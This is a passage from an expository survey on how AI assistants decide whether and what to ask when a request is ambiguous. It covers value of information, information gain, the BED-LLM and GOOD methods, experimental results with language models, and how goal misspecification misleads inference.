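Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied expected utility to LookOut, an assistant in Microsoft Outlook. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability p that they wanted to schedule something, then opened the calendar, asked the person, or did nothing.

Horvitz's method compares the expected utility of doing nothing, acting and asking. Suppose, for example, that failing to help lowers utility by 4, opening the calendar when the person doesn't want it lowers it by 10, and asking always lowers it by 1.

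| Response | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4p |
| Ask | 1 |
| Open the calendar | 10(1 − p) |

LookOut should do nothing if p is below 0.25, open the calendar if p is above 0.9, and ask if p is in between. If the loss from asking were more than about 2.9, LookOut would do best never to ask, because either opening the calendar or doing nothing would have a lower expected loss at every value of p.

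LookOut didn't have to repeat this calculation for every email, since two thresholds were enough. People could either set the utilities or choose the thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that anyone who chooses a threshold is implicitly making assumptions about the utilities.

LookOut could also do only part of the job when its inference was uncertain. If it couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar for the whole week. Like the flexible ticket, this kind of fallback makes asking less valuable.

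### When simpler rules give the same result

Many assistants use a confidence threshold and ask whenever they are less sure than some fixed level. If one reliable answer would settle the matter and a mistake costs L, a question is worth asking when (1 − p)L is greater than c, where p is the probability that the assistant's best guess is right. This is the same as a threshold of

p < 1 − c / L

A confidence threshold therefore agrees with value of information if every decision has the same ratio of c to L. In the booking example, the right threshold for the city is 0.97, while the seat isn't worth asking about at any level of confidence. No single threshold works for both, because the assistant asks both questions if the threshold is above 0.9, only about the seat if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and nothing if it is lower.

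A fixed number of questions works if requests are about equally ambiguous, have similar stakes, and become clear after about the same number of answers. It also works well when questions take little time or effort, because asking too many does little harm.

Information gain and value of information are identical in the special case where the assistant's only action is to report a probability for each goal, and its utility is the logarithm (base 2) of the probability it gave to the true goal. Its best report is its actual belief b, which has an expected utility of −H(b), so the value of a question is the expected fall in entropy.

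Information gain can also be a better guide than one-step value of information if all mistakes are equally bad and the assistant will ask many questions. Suppose it has to guess one of 100 equally likely animals. "Is it a mammal?" and "Is it an otter?" both raise the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, so they have the same one-step value. But the mammal question splits the list much more evenly, so the assistant will usually need fewer questions later.

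Information gain alone can't determine when the assistant should stop asking questions, because it is measured in bits and the downsides of asking are in other units. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) address this problem for the design of experiments in *Pragmatic Curiosity*. They score each experiment by multiplying its information gain by a conversion factor β and subtracting the expected regret from its outcome.

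In the flight example, no exchange rate between bits and cost would be enough by itself to decide which questions to ask. The city question provides 0.47 bits at a cost of 3, so it is worth asking only if a bit is worth at least 6.4. At that rate, the seat question would look worth asking too. Li and colleagues avoid this kind of mistake by first choosing which unknowns should count, and would presumably leave out the seat.

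### Testing the rule with language models

Dong and colleagues tested the clarify-or-commit rule in January 2026 with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. For each candidate question, the language model predicted how people with different goals would answer and estimated how likely each goal would be after each possible answer. The assistant used these estimates to calculate the question's value, looking one step ahead.

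There were four tasks:

- Guess one of 100 animals. A correct guess was worth 1.
- Diagnose one of 15 diseases, based on real conversations between doctors and patients. A correct diagnosis was worth 10.
- Predict which of three flights someone would prefer, given five of their earlier choices.
- Buy a product in a simulated online shop after the researchers had removed details from the request.

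Dong and colleagues compared the rule with assistants that never asked questions, asked a fixed number, asked until their stated confidence reached a threshold, or decided for themselves when to stop. The table shows the scores after subtracting the penalty for questions. It combines the first two tasks, as they do. Their figures correspond to ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the highest possible score before the penalty is 20. "Best other" is the highest score of any other method, including all the thresholds and fixed numbers they tried.

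| Task | Cost per question | GPT-4.1, VoI | GPT-4.1, best other | Gemini, VoI | Gemini, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and diagnoses | 0.01 | 14.14 | 14.40 | 7.38 | 5.96 |
| Animals and diagnoses | 0.05 | 9.07 | 8.30 | 4.05 | 3.79 |
| Flights | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Flights | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Shopping | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Shopping | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

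The rule came first in seven of these 12 comparisons, tied in two and lost in three. This is a good result because the other methods were scored at their best settings, which were chosen afterwards. For example, asking 20 questions per animal and 10 per diagnosis gave GPT-4.1 the highest score when each question cost 0.01, but the same setting scored only 6.00 when each cost 0.05.

However, the paper's main claims are stronger than its tables support. Dong and colleagues emphasize that GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 with the rule and 11.49 with the best confidence threshold, but this comparison leaves out asking a fixed number of questions, which scored 14.40.

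The paper also reports a gain of up to 1.36 points "in high-cost settings". The figure comes from a separate table for Gemini on animals and diagnoses, where the rule scored 5.01 and the best other method scored 3.65 at a cost of 0.05. The full results give 4.05 and 3.79 for the same model, task and cost, a gain of only 0.26. The paper doesn't explain the difference. In the separate table, the rule also lost at the two highest costs, by 0.90 points at 0.10 and by 0.96 at 0.20, where not asking at all would have been better.

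Dong and colleagues report that the rule was best or tied for best in 18 of 20 conditions. They don't list the conditions, and in their tables another method did better in at least five, though by only 0.01 in one and 0.02 in another.

One example shows how the rule is supposed to respond to the stakes. In an animal game, the rule stopped after 8 questions and guessed correctly, while the confidence threshold continued to 17. In a diagnosis, the threshold stopped after 9 questions with the wrong answer, while the rule continued to 13 and got it right. But GPT-4.1 didn't generally follow this pattern. At a cost of 0.05, the rule asked an average of 11.5 questions per animal, more than the 8.5 asked with a 90% confidence threshold. Gemini fit the pattern better in the animal game, with 4.2 questions under the rule and 11.3 under the threshold.

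It is also surprising that the rule asked any questions in the animal game with that penalty for each one. With 100 equally likely animals, the first yes-or-no answer is worth only 0.01, so a rule that calculated the value exactly but looked only one step ahead would ask no questions. In the published example, the assistant estimated the value of its first question at 0.26. The models probably overestimated how much one answer would help. That error may have improved the results by compensating for the failure to look further ahead.

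The method also needs information that an assistant wouldn't usually have. Dong and colleagues limited the questions to yes-or-no and multiple choice, so that the assistant could consider every possible answer. They valued a correct diagnosis at ten times a correctly identified animal, and gave every question the same penalty. A real assistant would have to estimate the stakes and how much each question disrupts the principal, which is likely to vary.

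## How are questions chosen when the possible goals cannot be listed?

Expected information gain is an average over all the goals in the goal space. An assistant can calculate it when the possible goals are eight drinks, but a request like "Plan a birthday dinner for my sister" comes with no list of goals to average over. The principal could want a table for two, a picnic or a surprise party.

Even with a list of possible goals, the assistant would also need to know how likely each one is before asking a question. A language model can roughly estimate these probabilities, but it often gives far too much weight to a few goals. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) asked a model 200 separate times for a famous person who fitted two earlier answers. Most responses named the same few people, such as Vincent van Gogh, although many others fitted just as well.

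When the possible goals cannot be listed, the possible questions cannot be listed either. In the VirtualLabs experiments, every question was about a plan that the recognizer had already produced. An assistant planning a dinner, by contrast, can ask any question it can phrase, so it has to come up with good questions before it can score them.

### Working from a sample of goals

The usual remedy is to replace the full goal space with a small set of examples that a language model writes. This is a particle belief, a belief approximated by a few weighted example hypotheses. For each new question, the assistant goes through these steps:

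1. The language model proposes goals that fit the request and the conversation so far.
2. The assistant discards any goal that contradicts an earlier answer.
3. The language model proposes several candidate questions.
4. For every question and every remaining goal, the language model predicts how a person with that goal would answer.
5. The assistant scores the questions, asks the best one, adds the answer to the conversation and starts again.

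People may do something similar. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Tan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studied how people guess which word someone is spelling with lettered blocks. One model makes a few guesses from the letters stacked so far and drops those that no longer explain the moves. This model matched people's guesses better than exact inference over every possible word.

Suppose the principal has already said that the birthday dinner won't be at home. The model proposes five goals, and the assistant discards one, a home-cooked meal. The other four are an Italian restaurant for two, a tapas bar for ten, a picnic for ten, and a surprise party for twenty in a rented room. The assistant treats these four as equally likely.

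| Question | Predicted chance of "yes" (Italian, tapas, picnic, party) | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy once the goal is known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Will you eat at a restaurant?" | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| "Are more than four people coming?" | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 bits |
| "Is it a surprise?" | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 bits |
| "Does your sister like her job?" | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

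The assistant asks whether the dinner will be at a restaurant. If the answer is yes, it keeps the Italian restaurant and the tapas bar, and the model generates more restaurant dinners to replace the discarded options.

These scores are useful as long as each question splits the sample in roughly the same proportions as the full goal space, even if the sample doesn't contain the principal's exact goal. If half of all plausible dinners are at restaurants, about 70% of random samples of 15 will contain between six and nine restaurant dinners. A question that splits the sample six to nine still scores 0.97 bits, so errors of this size have little effect on the score.

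Two experiments support this. In one game with GPT-4o-mini, Choudhury and colleagues found that five questions ranked in the same order whether they used ten sampled people or 85. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5-turbo guess animals and scored its questions on samples of 20. The questions chosen by score also ruled out more animals from a larger list of 500 than questions chosen without scoring.

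A biased sample is a bigger problem than a small one. If the model proposes only restaurants, the question about restaurants looks pointless. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore tell the model to make its list diverse and representative. This raised the average score of 330 test questions from 0.46 to 0.57 with ten sampled animals, and from 0.58 to 0.60 with 30. The instruction helps less with the longer list, presumably because the model runs out of obvious animals anyway. Even a varied sample may omit the true goal, which causes problems that the next section covers.

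### Measuring uncertainty over answers instead of goals

BED-LLM is the most fully developed version of these steps. BED stands for Bayesian experimental design, which treats questions as experiments, and LLM stands for large language model.

The two forms of expected information gain, one based on goals and one on answers, agree when all the probabilities come from one consistent model. Language models aren't consistent in this way. They give the same pair of goal and answer a different probability depending on which they predict first. The assistant therefore has to decide which of the model's predictions to rely on.

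BED-LLM relies on predicted answers. It uses the answer-based form, with N equally weighted sampled goals g₁ to g_N in place of the full goal space:

EIG(q) ≈ H(P̂) − (1/N) Σ H(A | gₙ, q)

Here P̂ is the average of the answer predictions for the sampled goals.

Choudhury and colleagues chose this form because answers are much simpler than goals. The answer to a yes-or-no question is one word, and the assistant can often read its probability directly from the model's output. A goal can take a paragraph to describe, and the same goal can be worded in many ways. If a model splits its probability equally among eight wordings of "an Italian restaurant for two", the entropy is 3 bits even though the goal is certain.

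Another drawback of relying on predicted goals is that the assistant would have to work out its current belief by averaging over the imagined answers to a particular question. Its belief about the dinner would then depend on which question it was considering, even before it asked anything.

The goal-based form can be better when the goals are simple and the answers are complicated. An example might be choosing between three diagnoses after patients describe their symptoms in their own words. Defining the goal to ignore unimportant differences also helps. Choudhury and colleagues point out that two programs can be written differently and do the same thing, so an assistant that writes code should measure its uncertainty about the program's output rather than the program's text.

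### The filter

Language models often propose goals that contradict information they have just been given. In one example from Choudhury and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini had been told that the target was a man associated with civil rights or social justice, but its list of 15 people included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks.

BED-LLM checks every proposed goal against every earlier answer. It gives the model one goal and one question at a time, and discards the goal if the model assigns the actual answer a probability below 0.2. This removed both women from the list. The filter works because checking one fact about one person is easier for a language model than naming 15 people who meet every condition.

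Goals that pass stay in the sample for the next turn, when the assistant checks them only against the newest answer. If too few are left, the model proposes more, up to three times. It writes the goals as a single list and is told not to repeat itself, which avoids the 200 near-identical answers described above.

All the remaining goals then get the same weight. This is a crude substitute for Bayes' rule. A goal under which the actual answer had a probability of 0.25 counts as much as one under which it had a probability of 0.99, while a goal under which it had a probability of 0.15 is removed.

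Equal weights can still be better than the model's own probabilities. Kobalczyk and colleagues compared the two in their ten-question animal game, scoring each method from 0 to 10 by how high the true animal ranked in a list of ten guesses. With GPT-3.5-turbo, equal weights scored 6.2 and the model's probabilities scored 4.1. Letting the model ask whatever question it thought best scored 4.9, which was also better than using its probabilities. With GPT-4o-mini, the three scores were 6.8, 6.0 and 5.5, in the same order.

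To predict an answer, BED-LLM gives the model only the goal and the question, not the rest of the conversation, because a complete goal should already contain everything that matters for the answer. When Choudhury and colleagues included the conversation, the success rate fell in 13 of 15 comparisons.

### Questions with unclear answers

Many earlier methods assume that a person's goal completely determines their answer. The second term of the score is then zero, and the best question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict. But an unpredictable answer can be useless for identifying the goal, as with "Did you sleep well?" in the drink example.

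In an example from Choudhury and colleagues, the assistant has to identify a famous man born in the 20th century. The answers to "Is this person European?" and "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" have similar entropies, 0.97 and 0.89 bits. Knowing who the person is lowers the entropy to 0.17 bits for the first question but only to 0.88 for the second, so the first question is expected to provide 0.80 bits of information about his identity and the second only 0.01.

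Including the second term needs no extra calls to the model, since both terms use the same predicted answers.

### Twenty Questions without a list of targets

Choudhury and colleagues (revised 2026) tested BED-LLM on the game 20 Questions. One language model asked the questions, and another, which was given the target, answered them. The questioner was told only whether the target was an animal, a celebrity or a thing. Each category had 100 targets, but the questioner was not given the lists, so its guesses were not limited to those targets.

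The table shows the percentage of targets identified. The last column averages this over the three categories and six models, including GPT-4o. All six models are from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them.

| Method | GPT-4o, animals | GPT-4o, celebrities | GPT-4o, things | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt the model for the next question | 45 | 45 | 34 | 30 |
| Prompt it to reason first | 62 | 63 | 49 | 40 |
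| Split the sampled goals as evenly as possible | 83 | 63 | 40 | 55 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 | 71 |
| BED-LLM without the second term | 88 | 64 | 49 | 58 |
| BED-LLM with uncertainty measured over goals | 70 | 55 | 26 | 42 |
| BED-LLM without the filter | 25 | 52 | 19 | 27 |
| BED-LLM, but the model picks the question | 70 | 50 | 42 | 39 |

BED-LLM came first for all six models in all three categories. The filter made the biggest difference. Without it, the score could be calculated from goals that the answers had already ruled out, and the average fell from 71% to 27%, slightly below the result for simple prompting.

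The even-splitting method used the same filter, so it is a strong baseline. It reached 83% on animals, which shows that filtered samples and a simple score already bring most of the improvement there. On celebrities, BED-LLM did much better than even splitting, and nearly all of that gain came from the second term, possibly because questions about people more often have debatable answers.

Better questions probably explain only part of BED-LLM's advantage over prompting. Each method also makes its final guess from its own beliefs, and BED-LLM filters its beliefs, which would improve the guess even if the questions were the same.

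Prompting GPT-4o to reason first worked as well as splitting the candidates evenly when the targets were celebrities, and better when they were things. Newer models reason for much longer, so we can't tell from these results how much BED-LLM would improve on prompting today.

BED-LLM's advantage remained when the questioner and the answerer were different language models. This matters because the assistant's predictions about answers will never exactly match how people respond. In a longer version of the game with Qwen2.5-72B, BED-LLM was still ahead after 50 questions, though by a smaller margin.

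### Film preferences

A person's taste in films has no name, and two descriptions of it can overlap, so a guess about it can't simply be marked right or wrong like a guess at an animal's name. Choudhury and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to turn the film ratings of 200 real people into paragraphs describing their tastes. A language model then played the role of each person.

The questioner could ask five multiple-choice questions, each with four specific options and "none of the above". It then recommended ten films, and the model playing the person rated them from 1 to 5. To choose each question, BED-LLM sampled at least five descriptions of the person's taste and compared eight candidates.

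BED-LLM's recommendations received higher average ratings than those from simple prompting, most clearly when different kinds of model played the two roles. Prompting was harder to beat here than in 20 Questions. Leaving out the second term removed the whole improvement. Without that term, even a question about someone's favorite ice cream can score highly.

In this test, the same model answered the questions and rated the films, using the same one-paragraph description for both. No real person answered a question or watched a film, so the ratings measure how well the recommendations fit that description.

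### When a program can supply the answers

Kobalczyk and colleagues use the simpler score, in which each sampled solution determines exactly one answer to each question. A question then sorts the solutions into groups by answer, and its score is the entropy of the answer. This is the even-splitting method in the table above.

The assumption behind it is doubtful for people but reasonable for computer programs. Suppose someone asks for a function that removes all elements that occur more than once in a list. Given [4, 4, 3, 5, 5], the function could return [4, 3, 5], which keeps one copy of each number, or [3], which drops every repeated number. Kobalczyk and colleagues call a request ambiguous if some solutions meet all its stated requirements but aren't what the person wants.

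In the experiments, the clarifying questions are tests. An open question gives an input and asks what the function should return. A yes-or-no question gives an input and a proposed output, and asks whether the output is correct. To score a question, the assistant runs all the sampled programs on the input and compares the results. It doesn't need a language model to predict the answers, so the scores contain almost no errors.

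The experiments used problems from two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and the harder APPS. The language model could ask four questions, and a correct program supplied the answers. The table shows the percentage of generated programs that passed hidden tests. "Scored" means that the assistant chose the best of five candidate questions, and "unscored" means that it used the model's first suggestion.

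| Benchmark and model | Before any questions | Yes-or-no, unscored | Yes-or-no, scored | Open, unscored | Open, scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5-turbo | 44–47 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini | 70–71 | 79.6 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| APPS, GPT-3.5-turbo | 31–33 | 62.4 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 77.3 |
| APPS, GPT-4o-mini | 35–36 | 62.9 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 87.2 |

Scoring helped in every row. How much it helped seems to depend on both the model and how hard the task is for it. Kobalczyk and colleagues suggest that scoring matters less for more capable models, which is true on HumanEval, where GPT-4o-mini had little room to improve. On APPS, however, GPT-4o-mini gained about 12 points from scoring, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did.

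Part of the improvement comes from removing programs with ordinary bugs rather than from resolving ambiguity, because each answer becomes a test that later programs have to pass. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that examples can help a model even when the request is clear. They also note that open questions take people more effort to answer. The experiment doesn't measure that effort because a program answered the questions.

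Their method doesn't determine whether a request is ambiguous in the first place, or when the assistant should stop asking.

### Training a model to ask without scoring

All this scoring takes place during the conversation, while the principal waits. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, July 2026) moves it to training, using BED-LLM's score as a reward. The trained model then writes its next question directly.

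Two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, were trained on 20 Questions with 1,000 targets in 20 categories. From each point in a game, the model continued in eight different ways. Training made the model more likely to make the choices that had led to above-average rewards.

The reward had two parts. The first was the expected information gain of the next question, which is at most 1 bit. The second depended on whether the model named the target within three questions. It gave 5 points for a correct guess and subtracted 1 for every other question, with later steps counting for less. After rescaling, a continuation scores about 0.8 on this part if it has a correct guess on the third question and −1 if it has no correct guess. The first half of training used only the second part, because the model rarely made specific guesses at the start.

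Hartmann and colleagues then tested the models on 100 animals and 100 plants, two categories that were not in the training data. The smaller model's success rate more than doubled, while the larger model's rose by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. Both models were as fast as before training, and 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM.

The smaller model may have improved mainly by guessing sooner. Throughout the game, it made specific guesses more often than the untrained model, while the larger model, which barely improved, guessed about as often as before. Hartmann and colleagues leave separating the effects of the two rewards to future work, so the experiment doesn't show that rewarding information gain caused the improvement.

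Hartmann and colleagues also found BED-LLM less reliable than Choudhury and colleagues had. It did better than the trained models on plants but worse on animals. With the larger model, it identified substantially fewer animals than the same model did without scoring. Hartmann and colleagues used a reimplementation and a model that the original tests didn't include, either of which could explain the difference. The result suggests that BED-LLM's performance depends on details such as how well the model can check its own proposals.

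There is weak evidence that the trained models learned a general skill of asking better questions, which would carry over to other subjects. Hartmann and colleagues tested this on MediQ, a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient before answering a multiple-choice medical question. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and its rate of confident wrong answers fell from 36.1% to 33.4%. The larger model's accuracy barely changed, from 54.1% to 54.2%, and its rate of confident wrong answers rose from 20.7% to 22.2%.

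### Goals that change during the conversation

The methods described so far assume that the principal has one fixed goal, even if nobody can list the alternatives. But someone who asks for cake ingredients may not have thought about the flavor yet. They might decide on a vanilla cake for 12, then remember that a guest doesn't eat dairy, and later ask for a particular brand.

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, model this problem as an Open-Universe Assistance Game. The person has several goals, each written as a sentence, and can add, change or drop them at any time, whereas in an ordinary assistance game the person has one fixed goal from a known set. The reward is the number of current goals that have been met.

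Solving such a game exactly is not feasible, so Ma and colleagues propose an approximate method called GOOD ("Goals from Open-ended Dialogue"). Each of its hypotheses is a short list of goals, such as "vanilla cake, serves 12, no dairy". After each exchange, a language model generates new lists based on the old ones and what the person just said. The method then ranks the lists and removes the least likely, but always keeps one placeholder list that means "something else".

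To rank the lists, GOOD shows the model two at a time and asks which better represents what the person wants. The winner gets two points and the loser has two points counted against it. If both seem equally likely, both get credit, and if both seem equally unlikely, both lose out. The score of a list is

score = α / (α + β)

where α is 1 plus the points for the list and β is 1 plus the points against it. The assistant acts on a list if its score is at least 0.85 and doesn't rest on too few comparisons. Three clear wins and no losses are enough, since 7/8 is 0.875. After one clear loss, a list needs eight wins.

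These scores don't add up to one, so they aren't a belief in the usual sense. Two lists can both score above 0.85, which is reasonable if the person wants both a vanilla cake and no dairy.

GOOD doesn't calculate expected information gain either. It gives the language model the lists that passed the threshold and those that didn't, and the model picks a topic and writes a question about it. In 20 Questions, letting the model pick from BED-LLM's candidates worked much worse than scoring them. GOOD's questions may be less informative for the same reason, although no experiment has compared the two methods directly.

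### Proposing goals is harder than ranking them

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step on 30 multiple-choice questions, using possible answers in place of goals. In one version, the candidates were 20 rephrasings of the five answer choices, so the right answer was always among them. In the other, the model proposed ten candidates itself. They used small OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini.

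| Method | Right answer among the candidates | Model proposes the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two candidates at a time | 100% | 33% |
| Ask for the most likely candidate | 59–63% | 32–34% |
| Ask for a probability for each candidate | 56–61% | 27–33% |
| Answer directly, without candidates | – | 37% |

Comparing pairs had a large advantage when the right answer was among the candidates. When the model had to propose the candidates itself, this advantage disappeared, and answering directly did at least as well. Better ranking doesn't help if the right goal was never proposed. With only 30 questions, the small differences in the last column mean little.

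Ma and colleagues tested the full method on four kinds of task: buying groceries, moving objects around a simulated home, writing Python functions and fixing problems in existing software. GPT-4o-mini simulated the principals, and another language model scored the results. They compared GOOD with assistants that didn't track goals and instead used the full conversation or a summary of it.

In every kind of task, at least one version of GOOD did as well as these assistants or better. This result is modest because there were seven versions, with different combinations of models and ranking methods. GOOD usually held longer conversations and cost more. The simulators had instructions not to reveal their preferences quickly, which may have favored an assistant that kept asking questions.

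GOOD's clearest advantage is that people can read its hypotheses. A principal could notice from the lists that "no dairy" is missing. Ma and colleagues gave GOOD much higher interpretability scores than the other assistants, but they note that the scoring penalizes any assistant that doesn't display its goals. They suggest studying how people would use the lists to make corrections.

### Assumptions and computation

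The methods differ in what they take for granted about the principal.

| Method | Goals | Answers | How it chooses a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active task disambiguation | Fixed, with equal weights for the samples | Fully determined by the goal | Most even split |
| BED-LLM | Fixed, with equal weights for the samples | Can be uncertain even if the goal is known | Expected information gain |
| Hartmann and colleagues' trained models | Fixed, with no samples after training | Yes or no in training | Directly, from training |
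| GOOD | A changing set of sentences | Free conversation | The language model picks a topic |

None of these methods account for how harmful a mistake would be, but an assistant can use the same samples to make a value-based choice, as a later section describes.

The methods that work from samples also depend on the language model to judge its own proposals, except when a program supplies the answers. Researchers can avoid this if the hypotheses make numerical predictions. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 proposed equations to describe simulated scientific systems, and a separate program fitted each equation to the data and calculated its weight. When both had to choose from 12 equations that included the true one, the program was right 84.8% of the time and Claude 79.3%, although Claude did better on two of the four benchmarks.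 No comparable program exists for birthday dinners, so the language model has to predict what the principal would say.

These predictions account for most of the computation. Suppose the assistant has ten sampled goals, five candidate questions and three earlier answers. BED-LLM makes one call to the language model to propose the goals, 30 to check them against the earlier answers, one to propose the questions and 50 to predict the answers. That is 82 calls for one question, while simple prompting or a trained model needs only one. If all ten goals carry over from the previous turn, the total drops to about 60.

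Kobalczyk and colleagues' formula gives 65 calls for the same case without any filtering, or 15 if the assistant can run programs to get the answers. With ten lists of goals, GOOD would make about 18 calls, 14 of them to compare pairs. In 20 Questions, BED-LLM considered 15 goals and 15 possible questions, so it needed up to 225 predicted answers for each question it asked.

Kobalczyk and colleagues argue that computation costs less than a person's time and will get cheaper, but the principal still has to wait for it. In Choudhury and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5-72B, an average animal game took 89 seconds with BED-LLM and 16 seconds with simple prompting. Hartmann and colleagues measured a much larger gap, perhaps because the two implementations ran different numbers of calls at once. In the small example, the 50 predicted answers don't depend on one another, and neither do the 30 checks,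 so an assistant that ran each group in parallel would need only about as much time as four calls in a row.

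## What goes wrong when the true goal is missing or the answer misleads?

An assistant believes that its principal wants either coffee or tea, with equal probability, but the principal wants water. The assistant asks, "Coffee or tea?" and the principal, who doesn't want to be difficult, says "tea". If the assistant treats answers as reliable, it is now certain that the principal wants tea, and it would have been just as certain about coffee if the principal had said "coffee". Either answer makes the assistant confident in the wrong goal, even though it calculates that the answer provides a full bit of information.

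If the true goal is missing from the list, asking more questions won't help, because under Bayes' rule a goal that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the principal says. Statisticians call this kind of mismatch between a model and reality misspecification, and it is hard to avoid when a language model supplies the list of goals.

The assistant can allow for a missing goal by reserving some probability, say 0.2, for "something else", which leaves 0.4 each for coffee and tea. It can also let the principal answer "neither". The table assumes that people who want something else but don't say so pick coffee or tea at random.

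| What the assistant allows for | Belief in tea after "tea" | Belief in something else after "tea" | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and tea only | 1.00 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Something else, but only two answers | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 bits |
| Something else, and people always say "neither" when it applies | 1.00 | 0 | 1.52 bits |
| Something else, and people say "neither" half the time when it applies | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1.07 bits |

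With only two possible answers, the assistant stays unsure whether the goal is on its list, because its belief in "something else" is 0.2 both before and after the question. If the principal can say "neither", that answer raises the belief to 1. The last row is probably closest to real life, where some people accept a listed option rather than object. The figure of 1.52 bits also slightly overstates how much the question helps, because it counts "something else" as a single goal. After hearing "neither", the assistant knows that its list was wrong but still doesn't know what to bring.

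### Why the assistant doesn't ask about the gap

An assistant that calculates expected information gain assumes that the person answering has one of the listed goals. If a fifth of people want something else, "Coffee or tea?" provides 0.80 bits on average, not the 1 bit that the assistant calculates. The question identifies the right drink for four people out of five, but for the fifth it provides no information and leaves the assistant certain about a drink they don't want.

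The error also affects which questions the assistant asks. "Would you like a hot drink?" could reveal that the principal wants water. But the assistant's list contains only coffee and tea, which are both hot, so it expects a "yes", scores the question at 0 bits and never asks it. If it reserves a probability of 0.2 for other drinks, equally likely to be hot or cold, the question scores 0.27 bits. An observer that maximizes information gain chooses questions on which its hypotheses disagree, but a missing goal shows up when they all predict the wrong answer. Choudhury and colleagues mention a related risk in BED-LLM: when a language model writes questions to split a particular sample of goals, the questions can fit that sample too closely.

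Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyze the same problem for a learner that chooses which data to collect. Such a learner relies on its model twice, once to choose the data and once to interpret them. Let f\* be the true relationship, f̄ the best approximation that the model allows, and f̂ what the learner ends up with. The average squared error is then the average of

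(f̄ − f\*)² + (f̂ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − f\*)(f̂ − f̄)

The first term is the error that remains even if the learner finds the best approximation, so no choice of data can reduce it. The second measures how far the learner is from that approximation. The third depends on whether the two errors are in the same direction. If the best approximation is 2 too high and the learner is 1 above it, the squared error is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. If the learner is instead 1 below it, the errors partly cancel and the squared error is 4 + 1 − 4 = 1.

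Expected information gain does not account for this interaction or for whether the chosen data resemble the cases the learner will face later. Tang and colleagues added a term for each to the score, and the new score worked better than information gain alone in their experiments with misspecified models.

Other researchers change the inference itself. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces ordinary Bayesian updating with a more general form, both for choosing experiments and for interpreting them. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) looks for the experiment that does best in the worst case. Defining the worst case requires a limit on how wrong the model could be, and the survey *Optimal experimental design* (2024) lists setting that limit as an open problem. These methods can make a wrong model less harmful, but they don't add a missing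 goal, such as water, to the list.

### Noticing that nothing fits

An observer can sometimes detect that the true goal is missing, because the person's behavior looks unlikely under every hypothesis. Ordinary updating hides this by rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the person takes a path that wastes three steps if the goal is L and five if it is R. With β = 1, Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives likelihoods of 0.047 and 0.007. After rescaling, the observer's belief in L is 0.88, even though L explains the path badly.

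Most methods fix β, the strength of the actor's preference for efficient plans, in advance. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) has a robot infer β together with the goal. Suppose β in the example is equally likely to be 1 or 0. At β = 0, the path doesn't depend on the goal, so its likelihood is 0.5 for both goals. The observer then gives β = 0 a probability of 0.95 and L a probability of only 0.52. If every hypothesis fits best with a low β, the robot can stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input.

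β = 0 is in effect another form of "something else". The same check works for answers to questions. Suppose the principal gives three yes-or-no answers, each of which had a probability of 0.1 under every listed goal. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely under "something else", its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.97.

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could represent three things that people might care about: efficient movement, staying close to the table, and staying away from the laptop. When the participants tried to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right goal. When they tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, a goal the robot couldn't represent, the robot had low confidence in every hypothesis.

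The check sometimes failed when the person started from a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop was what mattered. The check also made the opposite error, treating a single demonstration as noise even though the right goal was on the robot's list. This happened because people who were asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favored lowering it immediately.

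In a separate study, 12 people corrected the robot by pushing its arm as it moved. Sometimes they wanted to straighten the cup, but the robot only had a feature for distance from the table. With a fixed β, it wrongly changed how close it stayed to the table. When it estimated β instead, it made fewer of these mistakes and did no worse on tasks where it had the right feature. It still didn't learn to hold the cup upright, because recognizing that a goal is missing doesn't reveal what the goal is.

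### Closed and open questions

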